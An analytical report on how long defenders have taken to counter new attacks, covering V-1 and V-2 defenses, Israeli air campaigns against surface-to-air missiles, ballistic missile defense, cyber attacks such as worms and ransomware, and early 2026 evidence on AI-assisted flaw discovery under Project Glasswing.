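| Bombs observed | 2,934 | 3,791 | 638 | 125 |
| Destroyed by fighters | 31.5% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Destroyed by guns | 8.9% | 31.6% | 52.0% | 69.6% |
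| Destroyed by balloons | 1.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Destroyed in total | 42.3% | 58.6% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
| Reached the target area | 43.3% | 28.2% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

Part of the fighters' decline is simple arithmetic, because a bomb destroyed on the coast never reached the fighters waiting inland.

Some later accounts show a larger improvement for the guns. Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* reports weekly success rates of 17%, 24%, 27%, 40%, 55%, 60% and 74% after the move. Those are shares of the bombs that the guns engaged, so they exclude bombs the guns never fired at. The official figure for the third week of August is also 74%, but it counts kills by guns, fighters and balloons together. Comparing the guns' 8.9% of all observed bombs in the first phase with 74% of engaged bombs in August would exaggerate the improvement.

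### Why the guns improved

Three new devices reached the gunners that summer, including the American SCR-584 and the predictor. The SCR-584 was a gun-laying radar that measured a target's position precisely enough to aim at it. The predictor was a machine that used those measurements to calculate where the target would be when the shell arrived. It was very well suited to the V-1, which flew straight and could not dodge.

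The third device was the proximity fuze, which set off the shell when it came close to the target. With older fuzes, the crew had to estimate the flight time and set the shell to explode after it. Alexander cites an estimate that the new fuze was seven times as lethal against V-1s. Gunners could not safely use it inland, because a shell that missed might come down unexploded and kill someone. Moving the guns to the coast made the fuze usable, because the shells fell into the sea.

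Collier credits the move with the largest single contribution. The data cannot fully separate its effect from that of the equipment, but the guns moved within a few days, while success climbed steadily over about five weeks. A good deal of the climb must therefore have come from things that changed gradually, such as the supply of radars and predictors, the gunners' practice, and the number of guns. Crews also replaced hand-turned guns with powered ones that could follow a fast target, with 32 in place by mid-July and 379 by mid-August. Few of these changes would have helped as much on the Downs, where radar positions were poor and the new fuze was banned.

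### Defenses and launch sites

Both the Allied armies and the defenses reduced V-1 hits on London, and the leak-through formula separates their effects by treating launches and the interception rate as separate terms. The armies overran the launch sites in northern France at the beginning of September, which cut launches from about 90 a day between mid-July and early September to about 10 a day in the autumn, when Germany could launch V-1s only from bombers in flight. The defenses cut the share that got through. If 43% of observed bombs had continued to reach London after July 15, the city would have suffered about 570 more hits by September 5.

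The 83% for the last days in France is weaker evidence than the 74% before it, because the German regiment began withdrawing part of its launching line in mid-August and the gunners had fewer bombs to deal with. The two later phases are better evidence, since Germany attacked again and the defenses did at least as well. The bombs launched from aircraft came at night and often lower than before, yet only a tenth of those observed reached their target area. The numbers are small, especially in March 1945, but they show that Germany did not make the method effective against London again.

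The gains depended on having guns in the right place. On December 24, 1944, German aircraft launched V-1s toward Manchester from off the northeast coast, where Hill had not placed a gun belt. Thirty crossed the coast, and the defenses destroyed none of them. Only one hit Manchester, but the attack killed 37 people.

Bombing the launch sites and supply system achieved much less than the anti-aircraft guns did. From December 1943 the Allies wrecked most of the first set of launch sites, but Germany replaced them with simpler ones that were harder to find. Collier estimates that the Allies dropped nearly 98,000 tons of bombs on V-1 targets, about forty times the weight of explosive that V-1s launched from France delivered to London. He concludes that the defenses won the battle. The V-1 helped Germany somewhat even when it failed, because countering it occupied bombers, guns and some of Britain's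 fastest fighters.

The lag was about two months, from June 15 to the middle of August, by which time, Hill recalled, the defenses could count on bringing down between half and three-quarters of the bombs in any weather. But Britain had 18 months of warning, a working radar and control network, and new devices already on order. Hill had been expecting the new radar since February. In early July, a forecaster with this information could have seen that the bombs flew in a straight line and that the equipment best suited to hitting them was just arriving. Extrapolating from the guns' results alone would have suggested that the guns were nearly useless against them.

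### Missiles against aircraft in 1973 and 1982

In June 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and then attacked Egypt's army with little interference. Egypt already had Soviet SA-2 surface-to-air missiles, but they did little against low-flying aircraft. Over the next six years Egypt built a much denser defense, with overlapping missiles of several ranges and radar-aimed guns for the lowest altitudes. A pilot who dived to escape one kind of missile came within range of another weapon.

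On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel under the protection of such defenses. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, roughly a quarter of its combat fleet, many of them in the first few days. The mobile SA-6 was especially damaging because Israel had no effective way to jam it. On October 7, Israeli Phantom jets attacked the Syrian batteries on the Golan front using outdated information about their positions, and Israel lost six Phantoms while destroying one battery. The air force regained some freedom to operate on the Egyptian front only after Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal and overran missile sites, much as Allied troops had captured the V-1 ramps.

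Air defense took a little over six years, counting from 1967, to blunt the Israeli method of attack. The evidence was available beforehand, since Israel had lost several Phantoms to Egyptian missiles in the summer of 1970 and Egypt had then moved its batteries up to the canal. But outsiders could not easily judge how well the SA-6 would work, because no air force had faced it in a major war.

Israel restored the method on June 9, 1982, when it attacked 19 Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It flew small drones as decoys to get the crews to switch on their radars, which revealed their positions. Other drones sent back live pictures. Israeli forces jammed the radars and fired missiles that homed in on the radar signals, and aircraft then bombed the launchers. Within hours they had destroyed about 17 of the 19 batteries without losing an aircraft to the missiles. Syria sent up fighters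 in response and lost about 80 of them over the following days.

The reversal came eight years and eight months after the 1973 war began. A list of cases compiled in 1974 would have recorded the strike aircraft as countered, and that entry would have needed correcting in 1982. The same could happen to any recent case in which defenders now seem to have the advantage.

There were signs in advance. American aircraft had used jamming and radar-homing missiles in Vietnam, and Syria had kept batteries in the valley since the spring of 1981, which gave Israel more than a year to study them. The result also depended on many Syrian crews staying in positions that Israel knew and switching on their radars in response to the decoys. The attack is therefore good evidence about batteries that stay put, and weaker evidence about crews who move often and keep their radars off until they need them.

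## Why have ballistic missiles been harder to counter?

The V-2, which Germany first fired at London on September 8, 1944, was a ballistic missile, a rocket that burns its engine for a short time, then coasts and falls toward its target like a thrown ball. Britain never found a way to stop one in flight. Eighty-two years later, defenders can shoot down some ballistic missiles, but nobody has a dependable defense against a large attack. The reasons are physics, the cost of stopping each missile, and a shortage of interceptors. Forecasters need to separate these reasons because they last for different lengths of time.

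### The V-2

The defenders who beat the V-1 had time to track it, aim and fire. Hill wrote that the V-2 flew many times faster than the fastest bomber and reached England from Holland in less than five minutes. No fighter could catch it, and even perfect detection would have given Londoners only a minute or two of warning.

Detection became quite good. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of Collier's official history, describes the warnings that London's transport authority received from January 1945 so that it could close floodgates in the Underground tunnels beneath the Thames. Only eight of the 228 warnings were false, and only three rockets fell on London without a warning. The government still did not warn the public, partly because so many rockets missed the capital.

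Knowing a rocket was coming did not help anyone hit it. Frederick Pile, the general in charge of the anti-aircraft guns, proposed firing a curtain of shell fragments into its path. His staff thought 150 shells would have a one in 50 chance of success, while two scientific advisers said one in 100 and one in 1,000. In March 1945 a panel of scientists estimated that 400 shells would have at best a one in 30 chance. At those odds the guns would have used 12,000 shells for each rocket destroyed and stopped about 37 of the 1,115 rockets that fell on or near Britain. A few days after the last rocket landed, the Chiefs of Staff rejected a trial of the plan.

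Britain also tried to jam the rocket's radio control, but most V-2s steered themselves. Attacking the launch sites was hard because a site was only a slab of concrete in a road. Hill's analysts examined nearly 100,000 photographs of western Holland without finding one, and relied on Dutch observers instead. After fighter-bombers concentrated their attacks on one storage area in The Hague in February 1945, the rockets almost stopped for more than 60 hours, then resumed at the old rate. Britain did not counter the V-2 in the sense used here. The rocket attacks ended on March 27 because Germany withdrew the launching units, mainly for fear that the advancing Allied armies would capture them.

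Although no V-2 was ever shot down, the V-2 was less useful to Germany than the V-1. By Hill's totals, at most 40% of the V-2s fired at London landed in the London region, compared with at most 24% of the V-1s. But a V-2 took 20 times as much productive effort as a V-1 and carried about the same amount of explosive. Germany therefore put as much effort into each V-2 hit on London as it took to build about 50 V-1s. A V-1 hit took the effort of building about four, so a V-2 hit took about 12 times as much.

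Hill also thought that the small scale of the rocket attack had protected it. The launching units kept few rockets in stock, and new ones arrived a few days after leaving the factory. A much heavier attack would have required large stores near the front, which Allied bombers could have destroyed. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible, since bombing a V-1 depot had reduced V-1 launches.

British leaders also misjudged when the threat would end. On September 6, 1944, two days before the first rockets landed, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London no longer needed to expect rocket attacks, because Allied troops were overrunning northern France and Belgium. Hill's intelligence staff objected that the rocket could reach London from western Holland, and that finding no launch sites there proved little because Germany could build them quickly.

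### Decoys, numbers and price

An intercontinental ballistic missile can travel more than 5,500 kilometers and takes up to about half an hour to arrive, so warning is no longer the main difficulty. But most of its flight is in space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy nuclear warhead. The defender must either identify the warhead from far away or shoot at everything. Once the objects enter the atmosphere, the air slows the balloons and burns them up, but the defender then has less than a minute to intercept the warhead and can protect only a small area.

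Decoys multiply the number of targets at little cost to the attacker. Suppose an attacker launches ten warheads, each accompanied by ten balloons that the defender cannot distinguish from a warhead. The defender faces 110 objects. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for this purpose, enough to fire four shots at each of 11 objects. Interceptors cost tens of millions of dollars each. At $75 million each, firing four at one object costs $300 million, far more than adding another balloon. An attacker can also add targets by putting several warheads on one missile.

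### What the American tests show

The American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, destroys a warhead by colliding with it in space. It has succeeded in 12 of 20 intercept attempts since 1999, excluding a 2007 test in which the target failed. The prototypes hit in five of ten attempts and the later interceptors in seven of ten, including all four since 2014. Twenty attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since a true success rate anywhere between about 36% and 81% could plausibly produce this record. The latest success came in December 2023, when a U.S. Army crew fired an upgraded interceptor at an intermediate-range missile. Northrop Grumman, one of the contractors, called this the program's final planned flight test.

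The early interceptor tests were much easier than stopping an attack would be. In the first successful test, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor (CSIS, *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*). The first seven interceptors all took off between 2:22 and 4:39 in the afternoon (Lewis and Grego, *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, 2021). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) that the tests had not covered targets outside sunlight, a wide range of speeds and angles, or several interceptors fired at one target.

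The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, has answered some of this criticism. After the first success against an intercontinental-class target, in May 2017, the agency's director defended the test as a realistic copy of a threat that worried the agency (Defense Daily, *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*). In March 2019 the agency successfully tested two interceptors, fired about 50 seconds apart, against another such target (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*). But those are the only two successes against targets of this class.

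The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, concluded in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for fiscal 2025, that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The only intercept in a homeland defense flight test that year was simulated. DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries are improving their missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency can update its test targets and models. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reported that motor problems put the replacement interceptor 18 months behind schedule.

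Firing several interceptors at each warhead helps much less if they tend to fail for the same reason. If each hits 60% of the time and failures are independent, four shots stop 97% of warheads. If instead a decoy fools every interceptor in 20% of attacks, and each hits 75% of the time in the rest, the average hit rate is still 60%. But four shots then stop only 80% of warheads, so about eight times as many get through. Tests with simple decoys cannot show which case is closer to reality.

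Even in the favorable case, missile defense protects poorly against nuclear weapons. With a 97% chance of stopping each of ten warheads, there is still roughly a one in four chance that at least one gets through. Because one nuclear warhead can destroy much of a city, inflicting losses on the attacker that would have ended a bomber campaign is not enough.

### Deterrence instead of defense

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on deterrence, the threat to strike back so hard that an attack would make no sense. In the leak-through formula, deterrence reduces the number of launches but doesn't change the interception rate. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side's defenses to two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Negotiators feared that if one side built a missile defense, the other would build more missiles, and that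 the defended side might be tempted to strike first. The United States left the treaty in 2002 so that it could build a national missile defense.

No state has fired an intercontinental missile in war since the Soviet Union first tested one in 1957. Deterrence may explain this, but there is no way to tell how many attacks would have happened without it. Deterrence also requires an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose, and it does not stop accidental launches. Without wartime use, there is no countermeasure lag to measure, and forecasters should not count intercontinental missiles as a case of successful defense.

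Deterrence remains the main protection against a large attack. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a witness said the current homeland defense was limited and becoming less effective. Golden Dome, a planned system with several layers on the ground and in space, is meant to complement nuclear deterrence. The witness said its purpose was to defend against accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks, but did not list an all-out attack by Russia or China.

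### Shorter-range missiles in 2025 and 2026

Short- and medium-range missiles are easier targets because they fly more slowly and interceptors can hit many of them inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind. Across all its programs, most of them for these shorter ranges, the Missile Defense Agency counted 92 hits in 112 intercept attempts by late 2021, or 82%. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, and Israel's Defense Ministry reported intercepting about 86%. Such figures often leave out missiles the defender lets fall on open ground, but they show that a defender with enough modern interceptors can stop most of the missiles in a large conventional attack.

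Interceptor stocks are hard to replace. In *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026), the Associated Press estimated that the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran had reduced the American inventory of Patriot interceptors by at least 65%. The Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal. Patriot is a mobile air defense system whose PAC-3 interceptors collide with incoming missiles, much as the homeland interceptors do. Patriot is the only system Ukraine has that can stop the Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile.

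Ukraine's Air Force reported intercepting 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in the autumn of 2026 (eight in September, 11 in October and seven in November). It did not disclose how many Russia launched, but the research group Frontline Data Lab estimated 331 over 83 days (248 ballistic and 83 hypersonic). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) combines these figures to get an interception rate of 8%. If the launch estimate is a quarter too high or too low, the true rate is about 10% or 6%. Not all of the other 92% necessarily hit their targets, since some missiles miss or fail.

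The interception rate was higher a year earlier. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monitor of the air war, counted 108 ballistic missile launches in October 2025 and 106 in November. The Air Force reported intercepting 23 and 26 ballistic missiles in those months, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defense forces destroy over 11,000 Russian drones, missiles in October* and Ukrainian News' *In November, air defense destroyed over 9,700 russian drones and missiles* (2025).

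| | October 2025 | November 2025 | Autumn 2026 (83 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles launched | 108 | 106 | 331 |
| Missiles intercepted | 23 | 26 | 26 |
| Interception rate | 21% | 25% | 8% |
| Leak-through per day | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The comparison is rough because the sources may not count the same types of missile. The foundation's own rates for the two months of 2025 were 15% and about 30%. But the difference between the years is large. Launches per day rose by about 14%, while interceptions per day fell by about 60%, so the rate fell mostly because Ukraine shot down fewer missiles.

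A shortage of interceptors probably explains much of the difficulty. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month, about a quarter of what it had received under President Biden. About 60 more were waiting for the Pentagon's approval, including some that European countries had already paid for. *Hegseth holds up 60 Patriot interceptors for Ukraine despite NATO funding* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) cites an NBC report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was personally holding up the delivery. NATO denied that anything was blocked. *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes* (Zoria, 2026) explains that NATO was counting what allies had paid for and received, while Ukraine was referring to batches that Washington had not cleared. *Zelensky accuses Hegseth of delaying Patriot missile deliveries for weeks*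 (Cook, 2026) adds that American officials were worried about their own stocks.

The 60 delayed interceptors would have helped, but not enough to restore a good defense. If crews had fired two at each target and every pair had succeeded, they would have stopped 30 more missiles and raised the interception rate from 8% to 17%. Russia also mixes ballistic missiles with drones, cruise missiles and decoys, and Ukraine has too few Patriot batteries to cover every city.

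### How long each obstacle lasts

An advantage that rests on physics can last for decades before someone invents a way around it. No army tried to shoot down ballistic missiles in combat until the 1991 Gulf War, 47 years after the first V-2 attacks, and analysts still dispute how many Iraqi missiles the Patriots hit. The best sign that such an advantage is ending is a successful interception under conditions close to war. By that standard, telling warheads from good decoys in space is still an unsolved problem.

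Cost favors the attacker as long as adding a missile or decoy is cheaper than stopping it, which may be indefinitely. A cheaper interceptor could change that. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point is building one called Freyja with the German company Hensoldt, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's top strike-drone maker moves into ballistic missile defense*. Destroying launchers could also change it, because each launcher can fire many missiles, and Ukraine is trying to do this with drones. The attacker may also be the one overspending, as with the expensive V-2.

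A shortage of supply is the easiest of the three to forecast because manufacturers publish production plans. Lockheed Martin delivered more than 600 of the newest PAC-3 interceptors in 2025 and aims for a capacity of 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. At its autumn 2026 pace, Russia would fire about 1,450 missiles a year, and Ukraine would need about 2,900 interceptors to fire two at each. That is more than the planned capacity, and other countries want the same interceptors. The shortage could also ease within weeks after a decision in Washington, or worsen as quickly if another war began in the Middle East.

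## Which cyber attacks were countered before AI, and which were not?

A software company that has written a fix can copy it to a billion machines for almost nothing, so it does not face the kind of interceptor shortage that has weakened Ukraine's missile defense. A fix that reaches users without any effort on their part can nearly end a whole kind of attack. Most of the attacks that have lasted for decades rely on someone failing to act, or harm people other than those who could have prevented them.

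### Self-spreading worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988, reached perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Worms became a regular problem much later, once most computers ran similar software. Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001, and Slammer reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes in January 2003. Blaster followed that August, using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in mid-July. A survey of 19 research universities found that they spent an average of about $300,000 each in five weeks cleaning up after Blaster.

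Windows XP already had a firewall, which drops incoming traffic the user has not asked for, but Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004) explains that it was normally off. Within days of the Blaster worm's release, Microsoft decided to switch it on in new copies, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update to XP that turned on the firewall in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert.

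Windows XP Service Pack 2 had a large effect on Blaster infections. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reported that Microsoft's cleaning tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies of the worm a day. In Microsoft's case study, 79% of the removals came from the original version of XP and 21% from Service Pack 1, while infections on Service Pack 2 were almost nonexistent. The same worm was attacking old and new versions at the same time, so a loss of interest among attackers cannot explain the difference.

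Firewalls can stop a worm without protecting every machine. Suppose an infected computer tries a million random addresses before its owner cleans it, and one address in 100,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine. It infects ten others, each of which infects ten more. If firewalls hide 95% of the vulnerable machines, each infected computer infects an average of only 0.5 others, and the outbreak dies out even though 5% of the machines are still exposed. Partial protection doesn't stop most other attacks this way, because an intruder who picks victims one at a time can go after the exposed 5%.

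The countermeasure lag depends on the starting point. Service Pack 2 came almost 16 years after the Morris worm, but damaging worms were rare for most of that time. A better estimate for Windows worms is about three years, counted from Code Red.

eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* called Sasser, which appeared in the spring of 2004, the last of the great network worms. Attackers kept writing malicious software for similar flaws, often within a day or two, but none of it became a significant worm. That judgment was premature. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected up to 12 million machines by some estimates, according to a news story that Vulners carries. It also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, which a firewall does little to stop. Infections began to fall in 2011, the year Microsoft stopped older versions of Windows from automatically running programs on such drives.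 In May 2017 the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers with a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Microsoft had therefore countered worms on up-to-date Windows machines, but not on neglected ones.

Attackers also switched methods. By late 2006, Microsoft's tool had cleaned 5.7 million computers and removed a backdoor Trojan from 62% of them (SANS Internet Storm Center's *Backdoor Trojans significant and tangible threat to Windows users* summarizes the figures). A backdoor Trojan is a hidden program that lets an outsider control the machine. Many arrive by email or download, so the user lets them past the firewall.

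### Attacks on a program's memory

The Morris worm and many later worms used memory corruption. In the classic form, a program reserves room for 100 characters and does not check that the input fits. An attacker sends 200, and the extra characters overwrite neighboring memory, including the address of the instructions that the program will run next. The attacker chooses those characters so that the new address leads to instructions in the input.

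Each of the main protections blocks one step of the attack. From 1998, programmers could place a secret value next to the address and have the program stop if the value changed. Windows XP Service Pack 2 let processors block instructions stored as data from running, and Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* lists reducing such exploits among the update's aims. Windows Vista, which went on sale in 2007, loaded system code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker no longer knew where to point the program.

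Attackers found ways around all three. They now string together pieces of the program's own code instead of supplying their own, and use a separate flaw to find where those pieces are in memory. Early versions of Vista loaded code at one of 256 random positions, so a guess had a 1 in 256 chance of working, and a wrong one usually crashed the program. An attacker who could read one address from memory did not need to guess.

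Attacks that once needed a single flaw now often need several. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite rising prices for zero-days, which is consistent with this, although growing demand from governments could also raise prices. They also note that memory errors have for decades made up about 70% of the flaws Microsoft fixes. By the definition used here, defenders have not countered memory corruption in 38 years, though they have made it much harder to exploit. Google has had more success by preventing the errors. It halved the number in Android, largely by writing new code in programming languages that rule most of them out.

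### Encryption

Encryption is defenders' clearest long-term advantage. Lengthening a key takes almost no extra computation, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The 1977 American standard used 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 found one in 56 hours. The standard that replaced it in 2001 uses keys of at least 128 bits. At the same speed, finding a 128-bit key would take about 30 billion billion years.

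Encryption gives defenders a large advantage, but only if they use it. In 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over strangers' accounts on sites such as Facebook, which encrypted the login page but not the pages after it. Web encryption was already 15 years old, but Facebook took about three years, until mid-2013, to move all its users to encrypted connections. Other sites did the same, and the attack stopped being practical on most of the web.

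*Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) groups end-to-end encryption with Windows Update as defenses that protect every user at once. But encryption does not stop an intruder who has the owner's password, and ransomware attackers use it to lock victims' files with a key that only the attackers hold. Encryption's record as a defense also dates almost entirely from before 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had found weaknesses in some cryptography.

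### Four attacks that persisted

The table uses Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which covered more than 22,000 confirmed cases between November 2024 and October 2025. The shares overlap because one breach can involve several methods.

| Attack | Early large-scale use | Years without being countered | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and stolen passwords | Mid-1990s (AOL accounts) | About 30 | 13% began with stolen passwords |
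| Flaws with a patch available | 2001 (Code Red) | 25 | 31% began with a software flaw, patched or not |
| Ransomware | 2013 (CryptoLocker) | 13 | 48% involved ransomware |
| Compromised suppliers | 2017 (NotPetya) | 9 | 48% involved a third party |

Phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or access, still works because an attacker can target every employee. If each of 300 employees has a 1% chance of falling for an email, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Training that halves each person's risk only lowers it to 78%. A better defense is a physical security key, which checks the website's address and will not log in to a fake one. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017.

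Most organizations have not gone that far. In Verizon's data, only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed cloud accounts that lacked a second login step (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Attackers are also moving to text messages and phone calls, which succeed 40% more often than email (Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but part of the fall came from a change in how Verizon sorts cases (Security Point Break, 2026). People were still involved in 62% of breaches (eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

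Ransomware existed in 1989, when a program distributed on floppy disks displayed instructions to mail money to Panama. It became a large business only once cryptocurrency made payment easy. Healey cites an estimate that some common criminal operations cost about $3,800 a month to run and can bring in up to $1 million. At that upper figure, a defense that cut revenue by 99% would still leave a profit. Good backups let a company refuse to pay for its files, so from about 2019 gangs also stole data and threatened to publish it.

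Paying is often the sensible choice for a single victim, but the money funds attacks on others. More victims now refuse to pay (69% in the Verizon data), and Healey and Jain cite a Chainalysis finding that ransomware revenue fell by 35% in 2024. This is the best sign that defenders are making progress, but the attacks have not slowed. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Those victims reported only $32 million in losses, which the FBI considers too low because many leave out downtime and repairs.

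Supplier attacks exploit automatic updates, a defense against worms. The updates work because customers install whatever the supplier sends, so an intruder inside the supplier's systems can send malicious code to all of them. NotPetya spread from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. In 2020 Russian intruders inserted code into an update from the software company SolarWinds that reached about 18,000 organizations. They went on to break into only about 110 of them, or 0.6%, so their choice of targets and their own capacity probably limited the damage. Customers bear most of the harm when a supplier is careless. Healey cites a RAND study finding that a one-day attack on an important company can cost its suppliers and customers many times what it costs the company.

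Slow patching has kept old flaws useful to attackers for 25 years. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations did more patching than before, but the number of flaws grew faster. Each patch can break something or require a shutdown, and a system administrator will probably get more blame for an outage than for delaying a patch another month. The data predate the AI models that became very good at finding flaws in 2026.

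### Does cyberspace favor the attacker?

Slayton argues that cyber attackers appear to have the advantage mainly because their goals are simple and defenders are poorly managed. Stealing a database is much simpler than keeping thousands of machines both secure and usable. Most policymakers believe the advantage is real because break-ins are so common, but a well-run organization can close much of the gap, since it has full access to its own systems and attack and defense require much the same skills. Attackers lose their advantage when they want a precise physical effect, since much of what they need to know about a factory is in its engineers' heads.

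Stuxnet is Slayton's main evidence. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, but stresses that these are order-of-magnitude figures. If the true amounts were $300 million and $30 million, the attackers outspent Iran ten to one. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate that well over half the development cost went into disguising the damage as ordinary breakdowns. Without half the cost, the ratio would still be about five to one. But in another cost model, Iran spent $7 for every $1 the attackers spent. That ratio differs from ten to one by a factor of about 70, so the cost of Stuxnet cannot settle whether attack was cheaper than defense.

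Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, called Stuxnet a likely outlier. Slayton replied that influential cases deserve study even if they are unusual, and that Russia had since caused blackouts in Ukraine by hacking the power grid. Valeriano also hoped that public breaches and war games would provide better data. Slayton answered that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, and that the organizers of a National Security Agency exercise did not count them, according to one organizer.

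Healey argues that studies of single operations miss the main problem, which is that one attack can hit thousands of victims. One of the most complete academic datasets listed 267 incidents between states over a decade, while a leading security database confirmed nearly 30,000 incidents of all kinds in one year. Healey attributes the attackers' advantage to the internet's design, which put availability before security, and to the large number of machines running the same software. Healey and Slayton disagree less than they seem to, because Slayton compares particular opponents and Healey considers the internet as a whole.

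Cost per target explains much of the difference. Stuxnet's makers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on essentially one target. A criminal who spends $1 million on a tool and uses it on 10,000 companies spends $100 on each, and no company can defend itself for $100. Defenders can also spread their costs. If Microsoft spent $100 million on a security update for 400 million computers, it would spend 25 cents on each. Forecasters should therefore ask which side can spread its costs over more machines, which in the case of worms was Microsoft.

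### New systems and old ones

Averages across all computers hide a growing gap in security. Among applications that the security firm Veracode scanned, the share without any of the ten most serious kinds of web flaw rose from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025, according to Healey and Jain. Over roughly the same period, the research firm Cyentia found that reported incidents per quarter rose to 6.5 times their 2008 level, and the median loss rose to 15 times its 2008 level. Stricter reporting rules may explain some of the rise in incidents.

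The increase fell mainly on smaller organizations. Since 2008, companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely, so the risk to a small business relative to a large one has tripled. Size is only a rough stand-in for how well a company maintains its systems, but large companies can afford security teams and most small ones cannot.

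Software that its maker no longer supports is worse off still, because it gets no new patches. Healey and Jain note that critical infrastructure still runs some of it. These systems fall further behind every year, even if the latest version of the same product is getting safer.

Defenders now find intruders in about 12 days on average, down from more than 400. Healey suspected in 2021 that the rise of ransomware explained much of this drop, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves to their victims. Healey and Jain later found that detection has improved even after accounting for ransomware.

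Patching times also depend on which companies are measured. Customers of Cobalt, a company that tests defenses by trying to break in, cut their median time to fix serious flaws from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days. In Verizon's broader sample, the time to fix flaws rose over the latest year. Companies that pay for such tests probably maintain their systems better than most, so the Cobalt figure is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary business will install patches when their number rises.

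## What has AI changed so far between cyber attackers and defenders?

Organizations were already falling behind on patching before AI models became very good at finding software flaws in 2026. Since then, makers of widely used software have found and published far more flaws in their own products, and attackers have exploited more flaws that were already public. Large software makers have gained the most so far, while organizations that install fixes slowly are probably worse off. The evidence covers less than a year, and much of it measures the number of flaws found, which is easier to count than the harm from attacks.

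### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organizations that it did not name, and to about 150 more in June.

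Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the 13 named organizations with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic has barred from its models since September 2025. The Chinese companies could use domestic AI models, but these were much weaker. In an American government test of turning flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 and a leading Chinese model scored 21. Because both groups could use AI, Mosk's comparison measures the benefit of a stronger model over weaker ones, not how much AI adds to human work.

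Mosk counted the flaws that each company published in the six months before and after the launch, and attributed the difference between the two groups' growth to the model. For example, if the Glasswing group's count tripled while the Chinese group's rose by half, the estimated effect would be a doubling.

The Glasswing group's disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies', or about 36 extra flaws a month for each member on a base of 29. The increase included serious flaws, with disclosures of high-impact flaws growing about two and a half times. Members' own staff found about 32 of the published flaws a month, up from 4. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so members were probably not just clearing a backlog of old reports.

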